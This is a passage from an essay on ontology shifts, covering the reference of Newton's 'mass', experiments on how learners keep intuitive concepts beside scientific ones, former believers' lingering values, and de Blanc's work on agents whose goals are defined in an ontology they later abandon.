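Hartry Field offered a way to avoid this conclusion in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). What Newton called mass could be either of two quantities in relativity. Rest mass, m, does not depend on a body's speed, while relativistic mass, γm, increases with it. An electron moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light has a relativistic mass 1.25 times its rest mass.

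Rest mass and relativistic mass each have some of the properties that Newton gave to mass. He thought that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. He also thought that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, since the correct momentum is γmv, where m is rest mass. Relativistic mass is conserved in collisions, but the sum of the bodies' rest masses can change. For instance, two lumps of clay that collide and stick together become warmer, and the combined lump has slightly more rest mass than the two had separately.

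Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton's word "mass" referred to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as being that the word was "partially referring" to both. On this view, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is therefore true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, because it is true of one quantity and false of the other.

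This explains how Newton could say so many true things with a word that had no single referent. Kuhn was still partly right, because nobody before Einstein could have described the two quantities or noticed that the word was ambiguous. But the explanation does not support his stronger claim that Newton and Einstein were talking about different things.

Norton thinks that "mass" refers to the same property in Newtonian mechanics and in relativity. He argues that whether a word can keep its reference despite errors depends on how many other things it might refer to. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, it contains ten coins, because it can't contain 10.2. Similarly, people who believed that the Earth stands still and people who believed that it moves were talking about the same planet, because there was nothing else similar that they could have meant. Norton argues that the same is true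 of mass. Both theories give the Moon the same mass, apart from tiny errors, and he takes that as enough for them to refer to the same property.

That works better for the Earth than for mass, because relativity provides other candidates for mass. Norton loosely describes mass as what measures a body's resistance to acceleration. In relativity, this resistance is γ³m when a force acts along the direction of motion and γm when the force acts at right angles to the motion, and neither is the rest mass m. All three are nearly equal for the Moon, so we cannot tell from the agreement Norton cites which of them Newton meant.

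Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass and describe the increase in relativistic mass with speed as an increase in energy. Experiments showed that rest mass and relativistic mass differ, but physicists chose which of them would keep the name "mass". Engineers can ignore the choice in most of their work, since the two differ by five billionths of a gram for a 1,000 kg car at 30 metres per second.

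## How physics learners keep old and new concepts

Physicists who accept relativity still use Newton's mechanics for cars, so physics has kept both theories. A person who learns a new theory might also keep both, or the new concepts might replace the old ones. Psychologists have mostly studied this question using ideas that people form in childhood and correct at school, such as the idea that the sun goes round the Earth. Some of these corrections resemble small ontology shifts, as when a child who thinks of air as empty space learns to classify it as matter.

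Timing people's answers might show whether they still have an old concept after learning a new one. If the old concept is still active, they should be slower and make more mistakes on questions where the old and new theories give different answers. Asking them what they believe can't show this, since someone who has kept the old concept can still give the new answer.

### Statements on which two theories disagree

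Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten domains, from fractions to evolution, with 20 in each. Half were either true under both the childhood theory and the scientific one, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", or false under both, such as "the sun revolves around the moon". The other half were true under one theory and false under the other, such as "the sun revolves around the Earth". Both halves used the same sentence patterns, so neither was harder to read.

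This amounts to a comparison between insulated claims and uninsulated ones. Nobody has to revise "the moon revolves around the Earth" on learning modern astronomy, although it uses the same words as claims that do need revision. The results for the five domains closest to physics were:

| Domain | Correct when the theories agree | Correct when they disagree | Extra time when they disagree (seconds) |
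|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |

In all ten domains, students were less accurate and slower when the theories disagreed, and the difference in speed was statistically significant in eight. Mechanics was one of the exceptions, but students got only half of the conflicting statements there right, no better than guessing, and many may never have learned the scientific theory. Fractions and physiology provide better evidence, because students got more than 70 per cent of the conflicting statements right in both domains but took over half a second longer on them. The delays in the eight domains remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, so even students who gave the scientific answer needed more time.

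The researchers also expected theories that people give up early in life to interfere less than those they give up later. The accuracy results fit this prediction. The paper reports an average delay of 0.51 seconds in the late-learned domains and 0.38 in the early ones, but the domain figures in its table average 0.30 for the late domains and 0.38 for the early ones. The table therefore does not support the claim that recently discarded theories cause longer delays.

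A journal article followed in 2012, based on a study of 150 students, according to Scientific American. It concluded that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" a person's first intuitions, as quoted in Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*.

The 2011 study scored the statement "fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame contains hot gas, so a student who knew more chemistry could lose a mark for answering "true". A more general objection is that people are slow to judge unusual examples even if they never had a mistaken theory about them. They take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, though few adults ever believed that penguins weren't birds.

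### Biologists and plants

Young children often say that plants are not alive and that some moving objects are. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, tested whether any trace of these beliefs remains in people who know better. According to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, college students saw words in rapid succession and had to classify each as living or nonliving. The words named animals, plants, and four kinds of nonliving thing: still artefacts such as brooms, still natural objects such as boulders, moving artefacts such as trucks, and moving natural things such as rivers.

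The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. They also had more trouble with moving things than with still ones, and with natural objects than with artefacts. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill then gave the task to biology professors at Yale and Johns Hopkins, who had taught for about 25 years on average. The gap between plants and animals was smaller for the professors but did not disappear. The professors did no better than the students on nonliving things.

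These professors had clearly learned that plants are alive, so a failure to learn can't explain their results, as it might for the results in mechanics. But the penguin objection still applies, because a tiger may be a more typical living thing than a petunia. Professors of cell biology may also think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else. Shtulman and Young (2023) make this second point in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*. They also apply it to a 2016 study in which science professors were slower on statements that set science against intuition in ten domains, because each professor was an expert in only some of those domains.

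Patrice Potvin and his colleagues avoided most of the problems with typical examples in an experiment on floating. They asked adults which of two balls was more likely to float. When the balls were the same size, people quickly chose wood over lead. When the wooden ball was large and the lead ball small, they still chose wood but took reliably longer. The materials were the same in both cases, so the delay must come from the difference in size, and it fits the childhood idea that big things sink.

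Evidence also comes from people who are losing the ability to suppress a first response. Shtulman and Valcarcel describe research in which adults with Alzheimer's disease accepted explanations such as "trees exist so that plants and animals have shade". Young children accept these explanations, but healthy adults of the patients' age do not. The patients had as much time as they wanted, so haste can't explain their answers. Some old ways of thinking therefore probably persist through decades of better knowledge. It is harder to say whether people store them or keep forming them again. For example, the sun appears to move across the sky every day, which gives people a new reason to think that it does.

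### Teaching changes the answer more than the delay

Shtulman and Young tried to remove the conflict between science and intuition. They used only two topics, life and matter, and paired a few predicates with many different things. For example, they paired "has weight" with bricks, where science and intuition agree, and with clouds, where they don't.

In the first experiment, 100 students judged 480 statements each. Between statements, one group saw scientific images such as force diagrams, another saw everyday images such as dumbbells, and a third saw only a cross. Scientific images raised the odds of a correct answer by about half compared with either alternative, but did not make students faster. Correct answers still took 1.06 seconds on average when science and intuition conflicted, compared with 0.94 seconds when they agreed.

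The images may simply have made students more careful, since the analysis found no sign that the images helped more with conflicting statements than with the others. Shtulman and Young consider this possibility but think the images more likely brought the scientific meaning of "weight" to mind.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it compared a subject the students had just studied with one they had not. Each of 138 students judged 240 statements, took a tutorial of about seven minutes on either life or matter, and then judged 240 new statements. The tutorial on matter explained, for instance, that vapours are matter even though people can't see them, and that lightning is not matter even though people can see it. In the subject they had studied, students' accuracy on conflicting statements rose from 81 to 92 per cent, and the gap between conflicting and other statements shrank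 from 10 percentage points to 4. The gap did not shrink in the other subject.

The extra time students took on conflicting statements fell from 0.14 to 0.10 seconds, but it fell just as much in the subject they had not studied. Practice with the task explains that better than the tutorial does. Shtulman and Young conclude that both answers still come to mind, and that teaching helps people choose the scientific one. The tutorial lasted only seven minutes, and years of use might do more. The biology professors still had a gap for plants, but it was smaller, which suggests that expertise helps.

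Brain scans give this account some support. In several studies, people who correctly answered counterintuitive questions, such as whether a large object falls at the same rate as a small one, showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Researchers associate these areas with noticing errors and holding back responses, so the activity fits the idea that people are suppressing an old concept. But the same areas are active in many difficult tasks, so it could also mean only that the question is hard. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* also cites imaging work from 2021 as evidence that the brain still encodes misconceptions like "moving things are alive" long after people learn the biology.

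In *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, Potvin (2017) argues from the timing and imaging evidence that several conceptions can coexist. He recommends, among other things, that teachers "stop the war on misconceptions" and pay more attention to whether a change lasts. If he is right, a good exam result shows that a student can select the new concept, but she may still revert to the old one when she is tired or in a hurry.

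### Heat and current as the wrong kind of thing

The timing experiments do little to explain why some scientific concepts are so hard to learn. The psychologist Micheline Chi has an explanation for heat, light and electric current. She argues that people sort what they learn about into broad kinds, such as material substances and processes, and draw different inferences about each kind. A substance can sit in a container, move from place to place and run out. A student who thinks electric current is a substance may therefore expect a bulb to use some of it up, leaving less to flow back to the battery. In fact, the current is the same on both sides of the bulb.

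Chi places heat and current in a different kind, which she calls emergent processes, where many small interactions produce a large-scale pattern though none is directed at producing it. Ink spreading through a glass of water is an example. Each molecule moves at random, and the colour evens out because more ink molecules leave the areas where they are concentrated than enter them. A student who has no category for such processes will classify current as a substance, and further facts about current won't help much, because she will interpret them as facts about a substance. Sellars makes a similar point about changes of category.

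Chi's theory implies that students should learn the category before the physics. James Slotta and Chi tested this in an experiment that Slotta describes in a 2010 account published by SERC, a science education centre at Carleton College. One group of students learned about emergent processes through topics unrelated to electricity, while a control group did a comparable task that taught them nothing about the category. Both groups then studied the same material on electric current. The students who had learned the category were better able to treat current as a process, and this changed both their answers to qualitative physics problems and the way they talked about them. Slotta and Chi did this work between 1993 and 1995, but the journal article appeared only in 2006.

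The test is well designed because the training contained no physics of electricity that could have given the answers away. But changes in how students answer and talk don't show that the old category is gone. Shtulman and Young's tutorial also improved students' answers without removing the delay.

*Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training* tried the method on third- and fourth-year engineering students. Misconceptions about heat transfer, fluids and thermodynamics often survive university courses in those subjects. The result for heat transfer was less clear. The paper suggests that the participants' earlier courses may have interfered with their learning, or that the questions may not have tested whether they understood the concepts. The first explanation would count against a simple version of Chi's theory, in which students who acquire the right category should be able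 to use it whatever they studied before.

Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish object to the theory itself in *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics* (2008). They argue that experts and beginners both move between treating something as a substance and as a process, and that this often helps them. Their examples come from everyday talk, classrooms and professional physics, including a recorded seminar by the physicist James Drake. They worry that if teachers insist on one category, students will lose useful ways of thinking and find it harder to become as flexible as experts. They admit they have no formal study of how typical their examples are.

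Electric circuits give a good reason to take the objection seriously. An electrician can think of current as water in a closed loop of pipes and correctly infer that whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. Water is a substance, but it isn't used up as it flows around the loop. The student who expects less current after the bulb is treating current more like fuel. She could correct that mistake by thinking of current as a different substance, without any idea of an emergent process.

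A defender of Chi could reply that an expert who switches between categories already has both, while the theory is about a beginner who has only one, and the training gave her the other. If so, Drake's seminar and the training experiment are compatible, and the dispute is mainly about whether the training has a downside for students. To find out, someone would have to check whether trained students become worse at problems that are easier to solve by picturing a substance.

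### One word with two meanings

The insulation explanation suggests another approach, which is to give the everyday and physics concepts of heat separate meanings. In everyday use, "heat" means how hot something is or feels, while in physics it means energy in transit. A student who keeps these meanings apart could learn thermodynamics without changing what she says about radiators.

Wiser and Amin (2001), in *Is heat hot?*, developed a way of teaching that distinguishes the everyday and scientific meanings of heat and then connects them. People ordinarily think of heat as hot, but in physics heat is energy, which isn't itself hot. A student who understands that a hand feels hot when energy flows into it can see why the everyday word works as it does. Wiser and Amin report that integrating the two views succeeded, and they relate this to the trouble young adolescents have when teachers present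 the views as equally valid alternatives.

This counts against the view that separate vocabularies are enough. Two meanings of "heat", each correct in its own setting, are roughly what insulation would require, but the adolescents also needed an explanation of how the meanings fit together. One reason may be that the settings overlap. A coat keeps its wearer warm, so in everyday terms it seems natural to say that it produces heat, but in physics it only slows the loss of heat from the body. A student who had learned both meanings would still have to decide which one applied to "Coats produce heat", one of the conflicting statements in Shtulman and Valcarcel's experiment.

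Students of quantum mechanics face a similar problem with the word "electron", because it can help to think of an electron as a particle or as a wave, depending on the question. Hoehn and Finkelstein's focus groups showed students switching between the two. In *Ontological Flexibility and the Learning of Quantum Mechanics*, Baily and Finkelstein (2014) argue from interviews and surveys that the category a student chooses depends on context. On their view, students draw on different smaller ideas as a problem requires, so there may be no single ontology for a course to replace.

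Baily's thesis, *Perspectives in Quantum Physics* (2011), found that some students both switched between the particle and wave descriptions and blended them. Some also distinguished what seemed intuitive to them from what they thought was the correct answer. The least flexible students were strict realists, who think, roughly, that an electron always has a definite position, whether or not anyone knows it. Even they knew of other descriptions but had not accepted them, so their inflexibility was not simply due to ignorance. They may have thought that only one description could be true, a belief that students who treat the descriptions as tools need not hold.

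In *Classical-ish* (2015), students asked, without prompting, when a quantum system behaves like its classical counterpart and when it doesn't. Experts do this routinely. The study suggests that teachers could help more students do it, but does not establish whether switching between classical and quantum descriptions improves their understanding. It also did not examine students' broader views about what quantum mechanics means.

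These students used the same word for both descriptions, so separate words don't seem to be necessary for keeping an old concept alongside a new one. The more successful students had some idea of when each description applies. They were university students, while the heat lessons were for young adolescents, so age may explain part of the difference. None of these studies included the most direct test of whether vocabulary matters, which would be to teach the same theory to one group with a familiar word and to another with a new one. Researchers could then measure the delay on conflicting statements in both groups.

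The results fit part of Dai's hypothesis, that people keep their old ontology and add pieces of the new physics to it. They fit less well with his suggestion that the new physics helps only in a few circumstances, because students gave the scientific answer to most of the conflicting statements about life and matter, even in a hurry. The experiments measured judgements, but Dai's hypothesis is mainly about values, and a professor's hesitation over whether a petunia is alive may not change how much she cares about petunias.

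Other experiments study concepts more closely tied to what people want. Shtulman and Young describe work in which medical settings led people to think of death as the end of bodily functions, while religious settings led them to think of it as a spiritual transformation. Someone who holds both concepts can switch between them as she does with the two meanings of "heat", but only the spiritual concept gives her a reason to hope that she will see her dead grandmother again.

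## Losing God, the self or free will

A woman who hopes to see her dead grandmother in heaven would lose that hope if she stopped believing in an afterlife. Insulation can't protect a hope about something the new ontology removes, but her other values might survive. Psychologists have studied what happens to people's values when they stop believing in God, a lasting self or free will.

In these cases, what people say they believe can change without a matching change in how they feel or act. Someone may say that God does not exist but still fear hell and give money to the poor. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, so even findings about fear or generosity often rest on what people said about themselves.

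### What former believers keep

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2020) compared people who were religious, people who used to be, and people who never had been. Its first study surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and about 21 per cent said they used to be religious. According to *People who have lost their religion show "residues"* (Emma Young, 2020), religious people rated themselves as the most helpful and cared most about everyone in a group doing well, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious. The researchers call this lasting difference between former believers and the never religious "religious residue".

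The second study measured some behavior by letting its 1,626 participants give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children and offer 5 to 15 minutes for another survey. Former believers gave less money than religious people but more than those who had never been religious. The offers of time were weaker evidence of residue, because religious volunteers offered more than either of the other groups.

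Young objects that the researchers asked about religion first, which may have reminded participants of religious ideas about generosity. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because the survey also asked about many other things. If a reminder of an abandoned religion makes people more generous, that is a kind of residue too, but we would learn little from it about what they do on an ordinary day.

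The third study used surveys of 31,604 registered voters in New Zealand from 2009 to 2017. In a given year, a person was much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose it and stop. This is better evidence because the surveys tracked the same people over time. But Young points out that plenty of people without a religion also volunteer, and that volunteering may be a lasting part of anyone's identity. The finding shows that many people's volunteering doesn't depend on being religious. To show that religion still influenced people who had left it, the researchers would need to separate that influence from whatever keeps other people volunteering.

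*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) later examined support for five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, support was highest among religious people and lowest among the never religious, with former believers in between. A third study, which followed 2,071 adolescents and young adults, suggested that religion's lingering effect on former believers may fade. *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done with religion*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers, reports that former believers valued security, conformity and tradition more than people who had never been religious, but the difference in benevolence was not statistically significant. The lingering effect on values was strongest among former evangelical Protestants.

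People who leave a religion may have been less committed to it to begin with. If so, their scores would already have been middling before they left, and a later survey would find the same pattern without any residue. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference poster on 1,304 American adults, gives some support to this explanation, as only 20 per cent of the former believers remembered having been deeply committed. The poster also reports no significant differences between the three groups in how they valued cooperation, including loyalty to family and deference to authority. However, people's memories of their old commitment may have changed since they left, and low commitment alone would not explain why former believers' values keep changing for years.

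Political views do not fit the residue pattern either. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples with 11,017 people from three countries. Former believers were more liberal than religious people and, in the pooled adult samples, also more liberal than people who had never been religious. In one sample of 1,857 adolescents and young adults, leaving religion predicted a later shift toward liberal views. If former believers were only losing their religious values gradually, their politics should fall between those of the other two groups, so some may instead be reacting against the religion they left.

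Economic games also provide contrary evidence. In *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, 766 Spaniards played several games, including one in which a player decides how much money to pass to someone else. Non-religious people passed less than religious people did. But two groups within the non-religious behaved alike, which the paper treats as evidence against the theory that parents pass their values on to their children. It suggests that recent events in people's lives may matter more than their early education.

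The residue studies are limited because they sort people by whether they call themselves religious, and someone can stop calling herself a Catholic and still believe in God. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines former believers' lingering negative beliefs, such as belief in hell. A person who still believes in hell has left the church but kept that part of the old ontology. The studies therefore measure what happens when people leave a religion, which can mean losing a belief, a weekly habit, a circle of friends, or all of these at different times.

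They also show little about how the change feels. One reader of Wei Dai's post on ontological crises described about two weeks of depression after giving up the idea that the universe has meaning, and was surprised that something so seemingly trivial mattered so much. The reader later decided that caring about things needed no cosmic justification, and reported loving life more than before. A survey taken years later could show this person's values unchanged and miss the crisis.

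### If God's displeasure outranked everything

Another reader of Dai's post gave a reason to expect more disruption. Suppose a believer's first priority is to avoid displeasing God. Let g be the chance that an act displeases God, and let h be the other harm it does. She chooses the act with the lower g, and compares h only when two acts have exactly the same g.

That almost never happens, because she can nearly always find some slight reason to think that God would prefer one act to the other. If moving to another city has a 10.01 per cent chance of displeasing God and staying has a 10 per cent chance, she stays, however much the move would help her children. Her concern for her children can affect her choices only indirectly, through her beliefs about what God wants for them. If she then drops God from her ontology, g disappears and h, which rarely affected her choices directly before, decides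 all of them.

The reader's second version is about justification. A believer may derive all her moral rules from the single premise that people ought to do what God wants, and without that premise she has no rules. The reader suggested an easy repair, which is to do what God would want if God existed.

Dai doubted that anyone has such a ranking, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. He thought that even people who claim to have it really treat God's displeasure as one consideration among many. In symbols, they try to keep

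wg + h

as low as possible, where w is the weight they give to God's displeasure. When they lose their faith they drop the first term, and h goes on working as it did before. Some choices will change, because wg used to tip the balance, but the person still has a full set of preferences to act on.

He added that someone who reasons by probabilities cannot give God's existence a probability of zero. With a strict ranking, any remaining chance of displeasing God would outrank everything else, so a believer who came to think that God almost certainly doesn't exist should carry on as before. Many people who lose their faith change how they live without first becoming certain that God doesn't exist. This suggests that they never had the strict ranking, though they may have had it and not followed its logic.

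The residue studies also fit a weighted sum better than a strict ranking, since former believers' values remain, on average, fairly close to those of believers. But a few people with a strict ranking could go unnoticed in the averages. Such people would most likely be among the deeply committed, who made up only a fifth of the former believers in the 2026 poster.

### Values that rested on ancestors

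A participant in an online discussion of AI and human values offered a similar example with no single God in it. A person justifies almost everything she values by saying that it makes her ancestors happy, and then learns that they are no longer around to be happy or sad. The participant listed four responses that might tempt her:

1. She gives up the values that she justified by her ancestors and keeps the few that had another basis.
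2. She values all the same things, but no longer because of her ancestors.
3. She values the same things for the sake of "making ancestors happy" in a more abstract sense, which doesn't require the ancestors to exist.
4. She keeps most of her values but changes those that ancestor worship had distorted.

Suppose she has kept the family farm and refused to marry outside her village. She could sell the farm, keep it because she likes farming, or keep it because her grandfather would have wanted her to. She could also keep the farm but marry whom she likes. Keeping the farm because her grandfather would have wanted her to is close to the proposal to do what God would want if God existed.

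The facts about ancestors don't determine which response she should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, advises people to go on valuing things that turn out to have parts, but this doesn't help her, because she has learned that her ancestors are gone, not that they are made of something. She can find out how much each value depended on them. If she still cares about the farm when nobody is watching, she had reasons for keeping it besides pleasing her ancestors; otherwise, it was only a means of pleasing them.

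The residue studies can't show which response former believers choose. If former believers' average support for tradition is midway between that of the other two groups, each person may have lost about half of that support, as in a mild version of the fourth response, or half of them may have kept all of it while the other half dropped it.

### Denying the self and fearing death

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described giving up the belief that some deep further fact made him the same person throughout his life. He came to believe that there was only a body, a brain and a series of connected experiences. He found this liberating. He wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls had now disappeared. He felt closer to other people and cared less about his own death.

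Parfit was one person reporting a feeling, and he had thought about the argument for years. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* treats whether his view would console others as an empirical question, and discusses his report alongside a study of Buddhists. Tibetan Buddhists hold that a lasting self is an illusion, and that people who see through it lose their reason to fear death and become more generous. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans.

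Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much their personality, likes, values and goals would stay the same over the next five years. All 60 monastics answered 0, meaning they would be completely different. This is an odd prediction about a person's likes and temperament, so they may have been stating a doctrine instead. On a separate checklist, 95 per cent of the monastics said the lack of a lasting self helped them cope with death.

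Nichols and colleagues measured fear of death with four statements about dying within a year, such as that it was frightening "because of the loss and destruction of the self". They also asked some participants to imagine having six months to live and one dose of medicine that would give them six months more. The participants could keep the dose or let a stranger with the same disease have it. The researchers varied how much longer it would let the stranger live, from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table gives the share who would keep the dose in every case.

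| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Non-religious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

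The researchers had predicted that the monastics would be less afraid and more generous, and found the opposite. Thirty Buddhist scholars had put the proper level of fear for a good Buddhist at 2.23. But the monastics' overall fear of death, measured on the full 31-statement scale, which also covers matters such as the effect on one's family, was about the same as that of most other groups.

The table doesn't show that denying the self causes fear. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese Buddhists also doubted that a core self exists, yet they were about as afraid of losing it as Americans were. Only the monastics stand out, and they differ from the others in many ways besides doctrine. The study also didn't follow anyone from belief in a self to disbelief. Parfit could compare his feelings before and after such a change, though only in his own case.

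The medicine question also measures what people say they would choose rather than what they do. Nichols and colleagues consider whether the monastics were more honest than the others, but see no particular reason to believe so. They also suggest that the monastics may have thought they could do more good with the extra months than a random stranger could.

Their preferred explanation is that the monastics deny the self but still feel like the same people who had the experiences they remember. Buddhist doctrine may have weakened only the idea that the self continues from one life to the next. Death would then seem like the end of the one self they still feel they have. This fits Dai's hypothesis that people's desires still depend on an old ontology after their stated beliefs change. But the monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so the explanation works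 only if they expect another life without feeling that it will be theirs.

Tibetan religious autobiographies provide another example. Milarepa, the subject of the best-known one, describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones. The official explanation for such passages is that "I" refers only to a "conventional" person, not to a lasting self. This seems to insulate everyday talk about persons from Buddhist doctrine. A conventional person can still die, so a monk could consistently deny that he has a lasting self and be afraid of death. Parfit held a similar view of persons and felt less afraid of death, so people who accept such a view can apparently end up either fearing death or fearing it less.

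Buddhist philosophers would not expect study alone to remove the fear. They hold that reflection can remove the belief in a self that comes from doctrine, but that only long meditation can remove the innate belief. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the result doesn't count against this claim.

### Free will in the laboratory

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported that activity in people's brains increased several hundred milliseconds before they noticed an urge to move a finger. Some scientists have used this result to argue that free will is an illusion, though others reject the argument. Some philosophers fear that morality would collapse if the public stopped believing in free will, while others hope that people would lose interest in punishment for its own sake.

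Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported the first experiments on how doubting free will affects behaviour in 2008. *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* describes their method. One group reads a passage by Francis Crick arguing that free will does not exist, and a control group reads a passage about consciousness that doesn't mention free will. The experimenter then measures a behaviour and uses a questionnaire to check whether the groups' beliefs differ. Vohs and Schooler found that the group that read Crick's argument was more willing to cheat on a test. Other researchers reported that such passages also made people more aggressive, less helpful and less interested in retribution, but several attempts to repeat the main findings failed.

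In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022), Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They considered three explanations for the failed replications: the replications missed a real effect, the passages didn't change beliefs, or beliefs changed without affecting anything else. They found that the passages do lower belief in free will and raise belief in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. But they found no evidence that this affects behaviour. Previously reported effects on social behaviour came mainly from studies with too few participants.

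The change in belief is usually small. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* repeated an experiment in which the Crick passage had seemed to affect how much people slow down after making a mistake. The passage again lowered belief in free will, by 0.20 to 0.33 standard deviations on different parts of the questionnaire, but it didn't change how people did the task. With a shift of that size, a random person who read the passage would have a weaker belief than a random person from the other group about 56 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the passage had no effect.

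Such a small shift makes for a weak test of whether belief in free will matters. Suppose that the passage lowers belief by 0.25 standard deviations, and that lowering belief by one full standard deviation would increase cheating by 0.2. The passage would then increase cheating by only

0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 standard deviations

An experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this. Pooling many experiments helps, but it can't show what would happen to somebody who gave up the belief completely.

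Nor can it show what happens over many years. The title of Why Evolution Is True's *A meta-analysis of many studies shows no long-term consequences* (2022) overstates the result, because the experiments mostly measured behaviour soon after people read a passage or watched a video. Nautilus' *Do We Have Free Will?* describes the effect on belief as temporary. The blog's writer also reports that he and many others feel benefits from rejecting free will, including more empathy and less desire for retribution. Like Parfit's, this is a report about feelings, and it comes from people who have settled on the view rather than read a few pages in a laboratory. It is compatible with the null result, but people who already had little desire for retribution may also be more willing to reject free will.

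It is also unclear whether determinism rules out what people mean by "free will". Compatibilists think a person can act freely even if determinism is true, and Genschow and colleagues cite evidence that this view is more common among the public than philosophers and psychologists may have assumed. When ordinary people say someone acted freely, they often mean that she made a decision and controlled what she did, and she can do both in a deterministic world. Many readers of Crick may accept what he writes about the brain and still hold people responsible, because their idea of responsibility did not depend on what he denies.

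Belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, may matter more than belief in free will. A later study, *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*, found that dualism was the better predictor of helping. This is a correlation, and religious people, who tend to rate themselves as more helpful, may also be more likely to believe in dualism. It doesn't show that someone who stopped believing in a separate mind would help less.

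## Artificial agents whose goals are written in one ontology

A woman who stops believing in God usually has other reasons to care about her children, but a machine may have only the goals its designers wrote down, and those may refer to things it later drops from its ontology. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so its designers write the goal as a rule about moving atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, so its goal is no longer well defined.

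An engineer with the same goal would keep reading the thermometer. Thermometer readings survived the end of the caloric theory, so the problem comes from defining temperature in lower-level terms, not from the concept itself. The designers defined it that way because the agent plans by predicting future states of its model and has to identify which of those states are warm.

### From four locations to five

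De Blanc works out a repair for a much simpler agent. It stands in a corridor that it believes has four locations, and it can step left or right, though a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to the other three. The agent then learns that the corridor has five locations. It seems obvious that the agent should still go to the right end, and de Blanc wants a general procedure that gives this answer.

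The procedure looks for a map φ from the new locations to the old ones, like the translation Dai's robot needed. φ gives the probability that each new location corresponds to each old one. The map may depend on how the locations are connected and what the agent sees there, but not on their names. If the two models have the same structure under different names, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

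The search also uses a second map, from the old locations to the new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, the agent can use either model to make the other's predictions. To predict where a step to the right leads from a location in the new model, for example, the agent translates the location into the old model with φ, takes the step there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the result is close to the new model's own prediction.

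He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the possible outcomes have true probabilities pᵢ and approximate probabilities qᵢ, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. Suppose the agent is at the left end of the new corridor and steps right. The new model predicts that it will certainly reach location 2. The best maps that de Blanc found give that outcome a probability of 0.715 when the prediction goes through the old model, so the divergence is ln(1/0.715), or about 0.34.

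Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be tables of where action x leads in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be tables of what the agent sees at each location. The best maps are the ones that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

Here A₀φ means applying φ first and then A₀, and each D sums the divergences over all starting locations. The first two terms measure how well the old model can reproduce the new one's predictions, and the last two measure the reverse.

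The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ instead of A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead of A₁φ⁻¹. Neither printed product is defined. In the first, A₀ turns a location into one of the three things the agent can see, but φ⁻¹ can only be applied to one of the four old locations. De Blanc's explanation in the text uses A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹, which are defined, so the extra factors are probably a slip.

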